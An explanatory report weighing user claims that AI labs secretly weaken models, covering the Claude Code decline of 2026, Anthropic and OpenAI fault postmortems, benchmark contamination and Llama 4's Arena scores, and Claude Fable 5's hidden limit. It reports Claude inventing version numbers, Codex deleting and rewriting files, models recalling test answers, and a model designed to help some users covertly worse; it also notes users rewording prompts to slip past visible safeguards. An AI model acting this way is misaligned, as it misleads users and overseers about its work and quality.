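The most direct evidence that answer quality rises and falls in a regular cycle comes from Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They sent the same physics problem to one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, and graded the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.63, with no significant trend, which counts against a gradual nerf of that version over those three months. They averaged each batch of ten and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves. The waves they linked to daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation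 in these averaged scores. Together, those waves moved the score across a range of 0.14.

This is weaker support for throttling than it may seem. Tschisgale and Wulff found no peak at exactly 24 hours. They explain that a daily pattern that differs between weekdays and weekends should instead produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours. They found waves of 21.0 and 30.9 hours, and attribute the mismatch mainly to the limited resolution of their data. The waves were also small compared with the noise. Each of the six had an amplitude of about 0.015. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone would give averages of ten scores a standard deviation of about 0.08. Nobody could notice a wave that small in a day's work. The study also used a single physics problem, which may not represent other tasks.

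The study also does not establish the cause. Tschisgale and Wulff note that busy providers may shorten prompts, send requests to quantized models or choose tokens from a smaller vocabulary, but they did not observe OpenAI doing any of this. Reduced reasoning effort is unlikely to be the cause because GPT-4o has no such setting, and usage limits would not have changed the grades. If the rhythm is real, lower precision, routing or other features of the serving system could still explain it.

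A fault can look like throttling to someone who works regular hours. The problem with Opus 4.1 that Willison described lasted more than two days, through busy and quiet hours. A programmer who used Claude only during the working day might have blamed heavy demand, but a few tests at night could have shown that the problem continued.

### Overfitting

In machine learning, overfitting means specifically that a model learns the noise and peculiarities of its training data along with the patterns that hold elsewhere (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). The model then does well on familiar examples and worse on new ones.

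Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 problems and keeps another 100 for testing. After some training, the model solves 80 of the training problems and 70 of the test problems. After more training, it solves 99 of the training problems but only 62 of the test problems. The model has overfitted, because the extra training raised its score on familiar problems and lowered it on new ones.

Users who call a model overfitted usually mean that a lab has tuned it to benchmarks and neglected real work. The test problems reveal the overfitting in the developer's example, but these users think the lab is aiming at the test itself, so only their own work can reveal the problem. A lab can tune a model to a benchmark by training on its questions or similar ones. It can also pick whichever candidate model scores best, as Mun logadan suspected, or submit a version that it never releases.

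A model overfitted in any of these ways will do better on benchmarks than on fresh tasks from the day of its release. Overfitting can therefore explain why a new model disappoints people who have read its scores, but not why a model that worked well last week works badly today, because its weights have not changed. Good results on new, private problems that resemble users' work would be evidence against overfitting.

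#### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the same kind of formula that labs use for reward models. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on this leaderboard. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second but fell to fifth when the site adjusted for length and formatting. Its answers were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd,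 although The Decoder cautions that score differences between models were often marginal.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what LMArena expected of model providers.

Some users made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* describes an anonymous post, supposedly by a Meta researcher, alleging that managers had suggested mixing test sets into the later stages of training. Nobody had verified the post, and many readers doubted that it was authentic. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets: "that's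 simply not true and we would never do that." He attributed the uneven quality to services that had not yet set up the new models properly.

Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying the team used different models for different benchmarks, which supports the complaint about substitution but not the allegation about test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that, by his own account, LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he was not a close witness.

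So users were right that the leaderboard score did not describe the model they had downloaded. But "overfitted" is a poor description of that model, because it did badly on the benchmark. The fall from second to 32nd place came from comparing two different models. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher who called the advertised results "fake", thought the version available from other hosts was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone.

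Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some companies publish only the scores they liked. Publishing only the best score inflates results even when all the versions are equally good. If chance moves each measured score by about 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but the test with identical copies is simple and convincing.

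"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports an experiment on the effect of training on Chatbot Arena data. The researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena, then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Llama rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

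A lab could therefore rise far up the leaderboard without improving its model's general knowledge. However, the copy with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, so the experiment gives little support to the belief that tuning for a leaderboard ruins a model for other work. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, though, and may miss the kinds of damage that programmers complain about.

New questions do not fully protect a benchmark either. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Chatbot Arena prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, so a company that collects one month's prompts has already seen some of the next month's.

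#### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination means that a model has seen benchmark questions or answers in training. SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability after its release in August 2024. It has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. For each one, the model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The benchmark was especially exposed to contamination because the original fixes are public and many labs train on public code.

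OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to draw out details the models could have learned only in training. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the repair and the description when given only a problem's identification number.

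This kind of memory helps because some of the hidden tests are unfair. Engineers working for OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix using any other name would fail. Another problem required a setting called `edit_only`, which was also missing from the description. While working on that problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced such a setting around that time.

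GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test, and the best published score had risen by 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months. OpenAI did not show that the model solved all 31 from memory, but it is hard to conclude much from a gain of that size. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

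The users' suspicion was therefore partly right. Models from three leading labs had been trained on some of the test problems, and scores overstated progress. But OpenAI's evidence does not show that any lab included the problems on purpose, since ordinary collection of public code would be enough to bring them in. It also does not show that the models became worse at real programming, because exposure to test problems can inflate a score without reducing ability.

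The theories lead to different predictions, and not everyone is in a position to check them:

| Theory | Real counterpart | Distinctive prediction | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerfing: weaker weights | A different version behind the same alias | A lasting drop from one date, at all hours and in every product | The lab; API users who repeat fixed tasks, in part |
| Nerfing: weaker product | Lower default effort, new standing instructions | A drop in one product but not in the API | Anyone who uses both |
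| Throttling: lower precision | Quantized weights | Slightly more errors on all kinds of tasks; worse at peak hours only if the lab switches copies with demand | The lab |
| Throttling: less reasoning | Effort settings, adaptive thinking | Quicker, less thorough work that improves at a higher setting | Users, where the product offers the setting |
| Throttling: smaller model | Routing | Normal answers mixed with much weaker ones | The lab; users, if the product names the model that answered |
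| Throttling: tighter limits | Peak-hour allowances | Fewer answers of the same quality | Any user |
| Overfitting: training on the test | SWE-bench Verified | Recall of test answers, and lower scores on new problems of the same kind | The lab, from its training data; outsiders, by questioning the model |
| Overfitting: choosing the best score | Private versions on Chatbot Arena | A score that tends to fall when the same model takes the test again | The benchmark's operator |
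| Overfitting: a special test version | Llama 4 Maverick | A lower rank for the released model than for the advertised one | The benchmark's operator; anyone who can run both versions |

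## When users reported a decline, what had happened?

The best-documented dispute over whether a model had become worse concerns Claude Code in spring 2026, because both users and Anthropic published evidence. The company eventually confirmed that the product had declined, but its explanation differed from the one users had been arguing about and accounts for only part of what they had measured.

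### One analysis under two names

Stella Laurenzo's analysis appeared in early April 2026 as an issue (a public problem report) on Claude Code's page on the programming site GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the account that filed it as hers. benvanik (2026) published the same figures, from the same 6,852 session files, on another GitHub page in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

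Laurenzo's issue and benvanik's page are one piece of work, not independent findings by two engineers. According to the heading on benvanik's page, Claude produced the text from "my extensive data". On Hacker News, a user called noxa claimed to be the author of the report in Laurenzo's issue and linked to a script on benvanik's account. Evidently the logs were benvanik's, Claude wrote the analysis, and Laurenzo filed it. Because Claude was writing for someone who already believed in the decline, its counts deserve more weight than its interpretations.

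The logs cover four programming projects from January 30 to April 1, 2026, and include 234,760 tool calls. Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to February 12, 2.8 from then until March 7, and 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Such edits can easily damage the surrounding code. For example, Claude sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment that explained it. Claude also needed more supervision, and benvanik interrupted it 5.9 times per thousand tool calls, up from 0.9.

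According to the analysis, the decline came from a cut in the model's reasoning, and Anthropic had then hidden that reasoning. Claude Code stopped recording the reasoning text in stages, with 1.5% of it missing on March 5, 58% on March 8 and all of it from March 12. The analysis estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the signature, a string of characters attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks that were still visible, longer reasoning almost always came with a longer signature (correlation 0.971). By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 in March.

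These figures are consistent with a real decline, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The 72 unread edits in the good period were 6.2% of all edits in that period, so it contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the bad one. The number of reads per edit also varied widely before anyone complained. It fell from 21.8 in the first few days to 6.3 in the following week, which is as steep as the fall from 6.6 to 2.0, and benvanik considered that whole stretch good. He could not look further back in the same detail because Claude had deleted his January logs.

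He had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. The analysis includes this change in its explanation of the 80-fold rise in his requests to the model, but not in its comparison of reads per edit. New projects involve different tasks, and somebody watching ten sessions will catch mistakes later than somebody watching two.

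One of the most striking figures is very weak evidence of a decline. benvanik used a script that searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude keep working. The script was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before, but he wrote it in response to this behavior, so it probably wasn't running before then.

### Cherny's replies

Boris Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He said it also made the program faster, because Anthropic no longer had to prepare a summary of the reasoning for users to read. He added that the missing text had probably misled Claude when it analyzed the logs.

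That objection applies to March, but the biggest drop came in February, when every block of reasoning was still visible. Cherny accepted that something might have reduced reasoning by then, and named the switch to adaptive thinking on February 9 and the lower default effort on March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account). Only the switch to adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the drop in late February.

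Some users found that the default effort explained their trouble. richardjennings wrote that he had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work. He then set effort to the maximum and had no more terrible sessions. Others had trouble even at higher effort. noxa said that he had already been running at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off, and koverstreet set effort to high but still saw Claude rush to finish its work.

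Cherny asked for examples, and a user, JamesSwift, sent him five sessions. Cherny read them and confirmed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused the errors. Claude had made up several details in them, including a version number and a list of software packages. It had done no reasoning at the steps where it made these up, while the steps with long reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some steps too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off while his team investigated.

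This is good evidence of a fault in those five sessions, but JamesSwift had picked them because they went badly. Turning off adaptive thinking had mixed results. One user reported a huge difference, but JamesSwift soon sent in new failures. By then someone had closed Laurenzo's GitHub issue, and a commenter asked Cherny why, since he now seemed to be describing a bug. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several power users had canceled their subscriptions.

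### The three changes Anthropic found

On April 23, Anthropic published the results of its own investigation, which traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

| Change | In force | What users noticed | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Quicker but less thorough work | Tests showed a small loss, which the company accepted |
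| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | It appeared only after a long pause, and two experiments masked it |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | The tests before release were too narrow |

Anthropic's tests detected the effect of lower effort, but the company misjudged what its users wanted. Along with the extra notices, it added a control for choosing the effort level and brought back "ultrathink", a word that users could type to get more reasoning for one message. Most users still stayed on medium. They may have been content with it, or they may have ignored the notices, as people often do with settings, so keeping a default is only weak evidence that a user likes it.

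With the second change, Anthropic wanted to save computation by dropping old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. After that long, a session's text is no longer in the cache and the server must process all of it again. Cherny gave the example of a session with 900,000 tokens, in which a single message after a long break could use up a large part of a customer's allowance. Because of the bug, the program kept only the latest block of reasoning at every later request. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind that step.

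The faulty code passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that started a new session and graded the result could not have revealed it. Staff were also part of an unrelated experiment on the company's servers, which made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had its models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code, along with the other code they needed to understand it, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

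Anthropic called long-idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) objected that they were normal for him. A power user who keeps several sessions open and returns to them after meetings would have run into the bug every day, while an occasional user might never have seen it.

Anthropic added the instruction to write less because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. To find the cause of the decline in quality, its engineers had to remove lines from the system prompt one at a time and run a wider set of tests after each removal. One of these tests showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This small drop on a single test does not measure how much worse the model became at ordinary work.

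Suppose three programmers used Claude Code throughout this period. One left every setting alone and noticed less careful work from March 4. Another had chosen high effort and noticed nothing until March 26, when Claude began repeating itself after lunch breaks. The third also used high effort but always finished in one sitting, and noticed no change until April 16. All three would have posted online that Claude had become worse, but they would have disagreed about when and how. Only two of the changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7, and none was in force between April 10 and April 16, but someone reading all the posts would see a single long decline with confusing symptoms.

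Anthropic had the same difficulty. It began looking into the reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

### What the three changes leave unexplained

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concluded that the symptoms in Laurenzo's issue closely matched the three causes. The symptoms are similar, but the dates do not fit. The logs end on April 1, two weeks before the instruction to write less was added. The bug began on March 26, when reads per edit had already been around 2 for more than two weeks. The third cause, the lower default effort, was introduced on March 4, but the steepest fall after the first week, from 5.2 reads per edit to 2.8, was in mid-February. noxa also said the default did not apply to him.

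Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better, and Cherny himself had found evidence implicating it, but Anthropic's report does not mention it. Opus 4.6, released that month, is another possible cause. A new model can behave differently, for example by reading fewer files before an edit, without any fault or cut in computation. The change may also have been in benvanik's projects. The published evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

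InfoQ reported that some Reddit users also complained about behavior Anthropic had not addressed. They said Claude Code was passing parts of their work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this was visible only in the detailed logs. If they were right, de6u99er's later suspicion about cheaper models had some basis, although passing on a subtask is different from secretly replacing the main model.

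Anthropic's own evidence therefore shows that Claude Code got worse for many users between March 4 and April 20. It had probably also got worse in benvanik's sessions in February, but the only evidence for that is one person's logs. Users were partly right about the cause. Claude had been reasoning less at the default setting, as they suspected, but hiding the reasoning had not made it worse, and hardly anyone could have guessed that a bug in idle sessions was also a cause.

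The claim about motive has less support. noxa wrote that Anthropic had tied reasoning to how busy its servers were and had hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. His own data hardly support this. Before March 8, estimated reasoning was about 10% longer in the evening and at night than in US working hours. Afterwards, when the rationing was supposedly in force, it was about 18% shorter at those times. Claude, in its analysis, instead singled out low points at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time and took them as signs of heavy demand. But anyone who compares enough hours will find some that look bad by chance, and the hour with the deepest reasoning, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks.

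Anthropic said it lowered effort and cleared old reasoning mainly for speed. InfoQ quotes a commenter who called this a "convenient excuse" for cutting costs. The two motives are hard to tell apart, since a shorter computation is both faster and cheaper, and Anthropic wrote that medium effort made customers' allowances last longer. It also told Fortune that computing power was scarce across the industry. So Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers in return for speed and lower usage, but it announced that choice inside the product, and nothing in the evidence suggests that it wanted to make Claude worse or planned the bug.

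### Three faults in August 2025

Users had made much the same accusation against Anthropic the summer before. Willison (2025) thought the company's first admission notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The 56.5 hours of weaker answers from Opus 4.1 were part of a larger problem. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped in late August in the systems that ran its models.

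The longest-lasting one was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic accidentally sent some ordinary requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers it was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic among its servers made the problem much worse. InfoQ (2025) reports a peak of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during the worst hour of August 31.

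About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because heavy users send so many. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 100 has a 55% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors were less evenly spread because a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there, so some people got one bad answer after another while their colleagues got none. Rates also differed by where people bought the model. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and was below 0.0004% on Google's.

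The second fault came from a wrong setting on some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From August 25, the setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, or obvious errors in code.

The third fault was the hardest to find. Before a server picks the next token, it finds the most likely candidates. On TPUs, Anthropic did this with a fast method that was supposed to be only slightly inexact. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different parts of the system could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the best one could be dropped altogether. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and the server drops it, the server chooses from the tokens that made up the other 10%.

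In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a problem that occasionally caused tokens to be lost. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault in the fast method. Tokens could go missing depending on irrelevant details, such as whether an engineer had switched on a debugging tool, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault had affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

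Anthropic's regular tests did not detect the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that grades only the finished work may show no loss. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations unless the user had reported them. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic, which had seemed routine.

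Quality had declined, though for a minority of requests. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices to customers, described the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected as small. This was accurate for most of August but didn't convey how large the share was on the worst days. Users who blamed routing or imprecise arithmetic were roughly right about the cause, although the usual theories assume that a lab does these things on purpose.

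Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had directly answered accusations that it was cutting quality to save money. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check its records, but the faults support the denial, since putting Thai characters into an English sentence, for example, saves no money. Efficiency did play an indirect part. Anthropic had chosen the inexact method of finding tokens because it was fast, then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

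### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

In autumn 2025, OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its rival to Claude Code, and they increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that the tool had been very good in preview but became "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks" after the general release. Others complained that it froze, possibly because of an outage rather than a decline in the model.

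OpenAI's own measurements showed no clear problem, but the company assigned a group of engineers to spend a week testing possible explanations. Tibo and the rest of the Codex team reported the results on October 31 in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025). They had found several small faults and some changes in how people used the tool, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

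To narrow the search, the team moved all of OpenAI's staff onto the version customers used and removed more than 60 switches that turned experimental features on or off. It also changed the feedback command so engineers could trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

The engineers then looked for conditions under which people stopped using Codex. They trained statistical models to predict from hour to hour whether users would stay, based on factors such as software version, time of day, customer plan and hardware. The results gave some support to a suspicion about older hardware. Direct tests showed that it performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. The team reported no effect from time of day, though there might have been one if OpenAI had been throttling the model at busy hours.

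The team also found a problem with compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex has the model summarize it, clears the text and continues from the summary. After several compactions, the model is working from a summary of earlier summaries. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions rose, and a growing share of sessions were using the feature. Users could therefore have had worse results on average even if the model and the software had stayed the same. The team changed how Codex wrote repeated summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

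Some of the faults were rare but easy to notice. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the rules for picking tokens made Codex switch languages partway through an answer, for example from English to Korean. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which was risky if anything interrupted it in between. Some users thought Codex had become slow. Response times had improved overall, but in a few sessions the model kept retrying a task and waiting longer each time.

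The team tested the versions of the program from 0.40 onwards, two months of changes to the prompt, and the effect of letting the model search the web, and found that none of these suspected causes accounted for a decline. It also found two extra blank-line characters in the text sent to the model but concluded that they made no difference. However, users had been connecting more and more external tools to Codex, and the team recommended simpler setups based on its tests.

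The inquiry still missed at least one real fault. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced it to a security measure in a version released on October 1, 2025. Programs started by Codex could receive different environment variables from those on the user's command line. These settings tell a program such things as where to find other software. Fitch explains that the programs then switched to other methods without an error message, which could make them seem slow. This happened only on computers with certain setups, so OpenAI's tests of each version could easily have passed. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than two months after the inquiry closed, and a fix followed the next day.

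Some Codex users clearly did get worse results, but a general decline remains unproven. Tests pointed to a mix of causes, including users' own long conversations and complicated setups, and OpenAI also admitted to faults of its own. Nothing in the inquiry or in Fitch's account suggests that OpenAI weakened Codex deliberately, but OpenAI ran the inquiry itself, and outsiders have to take its word for most of the results.

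### The complaints of August 2024

The later cases give reason to reconsider an exchange from August 2024, when Alex Albert told Reddit users who thought Claude had been "dumbed down" that it hadn't. Anthropic didn't publish a detailed report of the investigation behind his denial, and the users offered no careful comparison of old and new answers.

A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests had failed to detect faults that were affecting thousands of conversations. Similar tests in 2024 could have missed a fault as small as the original routing error, which affected 0.8% of requests, and Albert could still have truthfully said that nothing widespread was wrong. But the complaints may still be wrong, because users give many of the same descriptions when nothing has changed, and these complaints included no dates, error messages or repeated tasks that could point to a cause. The decline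 is unproven, so it is too early to theorize about its cause or any motive behind it.

### Why the investigated cases are not typical

Anthropic's two investigations and OpenAI's one all found real faults, but that doesn't mean users are nearly always right. Labs investigate when complaints are numerous, persistent or unusually well documented, which is more likely when something has gone wrong. Complaints that fade after a few days rarely lead to a public report, so there is little record of false alarms.

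A thorough search of a large system will also nearly always find some fault, whether or not that fault caused the complaints. The language-switching bug in Codex affected fewer than one session in 400, so it cannot explain why so many people thought the tool had become worse at programming. Anthropic's instruction to write less was harmful, but it came more than a month after the complaints began.

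Selection can also hide real faults. Labs decide what to investigate and publish, and faults that affect only a few customers may never attract enough complaints. The fault in Fitch's case came to light because one developer had the skill and patience to track it down. To estimate how often users are right, a researcher would have to take a random sample of all complaints, including those nobody followed up, and compare each with the lab's records of what it changed and when.

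## Have labs weakened or altered models without telling users?

The faults that Anthropic and OpenAI found in their investigations were mostly accidents, not the secret, deliberate weakening that users usually mean by nerfing. In June 2026, however, Anthropic released a model designed to give some users weaker answers without their knowledge. People found out because Anthropic had described the design in a public document.

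### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners. Both have the same weights, but Fable has extra safety filters, called classifiers, for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in an Anthropic app, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic treated requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train the largest models, differently from other topics. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage from the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities and risks. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic wrote that this would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would interfere with the request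 or with how Fable itself worked, rather than pass the request to another model as it did for the other topics. As recently as April, the company had said that it never intentionally degrades its models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company worried about helping other developers build AI systems that were as risky as its own but had weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the developers most willing to break the terms would gain the most.

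Until people objected, Anthropic had not explained why it hid the limit. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. For example, someone who sees a notice can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible safeguard at a narrower set of requests and so release Fable quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

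This argument has some force, since people who can't see a safeguard can't easily tell whether they have got around it. But people whose requests it flagged by mistake couldn't see it either, so they didn't know to report the error or try another model. Anthropic therefore had to rely on its own tests to know how rare false positives were.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It could still affect a large share of those organizations' traffic. If they made up 0.1% of customers, each sent an average amount of traffic and together accounted for all the affected requests, the limit would apply to about 30% of what they sent. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would make the share smaller.

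The visible safeguards weakened Fable for many more people than the hidden limit did. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, so up to 5% involved a switch to Opus. The share was higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, where 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus. Anthropic reported scores of 84.3% for Fable and 88% for Mythos 5 on those tasks. The protests that followed were still mainly about the hidden limit.

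### The objections and the reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who had also criticized Meta's Llama 4 scores, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for frontier research. He thought the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain more power over everyone else.

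Howard's objection would apply equally to an open refusal. Lambert objected partly to the secrecy, which a notice could fix. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, objected to the limit's scope, suggesting that scientists using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would also get worse help. Anthropic said the classifiers were narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but a cancer researcher using Fable had no way to check whether they had affected its answers.

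Programmers doing ordinary work had a similar problem, because when Fable did a job badly, they could no longer rule out that Anthropic had made it do so. The hidden limit affected only 0.03% of traffic, so it was very unlikely to be the reason, but anyone who already suspected nerfing could now cite Anthropic's own document.

Within about two days, Anthropic apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. It kept the limit. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable to develop frontier models, and that its serious mistake was hiding what it did.

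Making the limit visible also had a drawback. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. A weaker model could therefore answer some harmless requests that the hidden safeguard would not have affected, though users would know when this happened.

Constellation Research quotes Anthropic's explanation of the visible version, in which users see a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so someone who overlooks the notice could work with the weaker model for the rest of the session. Programmers who use the API get a refusal with a reason instead, unless they have set up a switch to another model.

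Outsiders had little chance to measure what the hidden limit did. Anthropic announced the limit's replacement almost immediately, and according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), a US export-control order took Fable 5 offline from June 12 to July 1. Anthropic also removed the original passage from the system card and recorded the change in a list of revisions. The card still describes early prototypes of the safeguard that made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning, but it does not give the released version's effect on answer quality.

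The protests were based on the system card, not on tests of Fable's answers. However, Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had "found" Fable quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. Anthropic had written that Fable would not do this. The article described the routing that users already suspected instead of the less familiar method that Anthropic had disclosed.

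### OpenAI's safety router

In 2025, OpenAI switched models without notifying users. On September 2, it had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A user's account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery of the router to September 27. Someone posted technical data on X showing that ChatGPT was sending some messages to "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. Many of the people affected had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that users had demanded back after GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August.

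The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing a safety router. He said the router could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It chose separately for each message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

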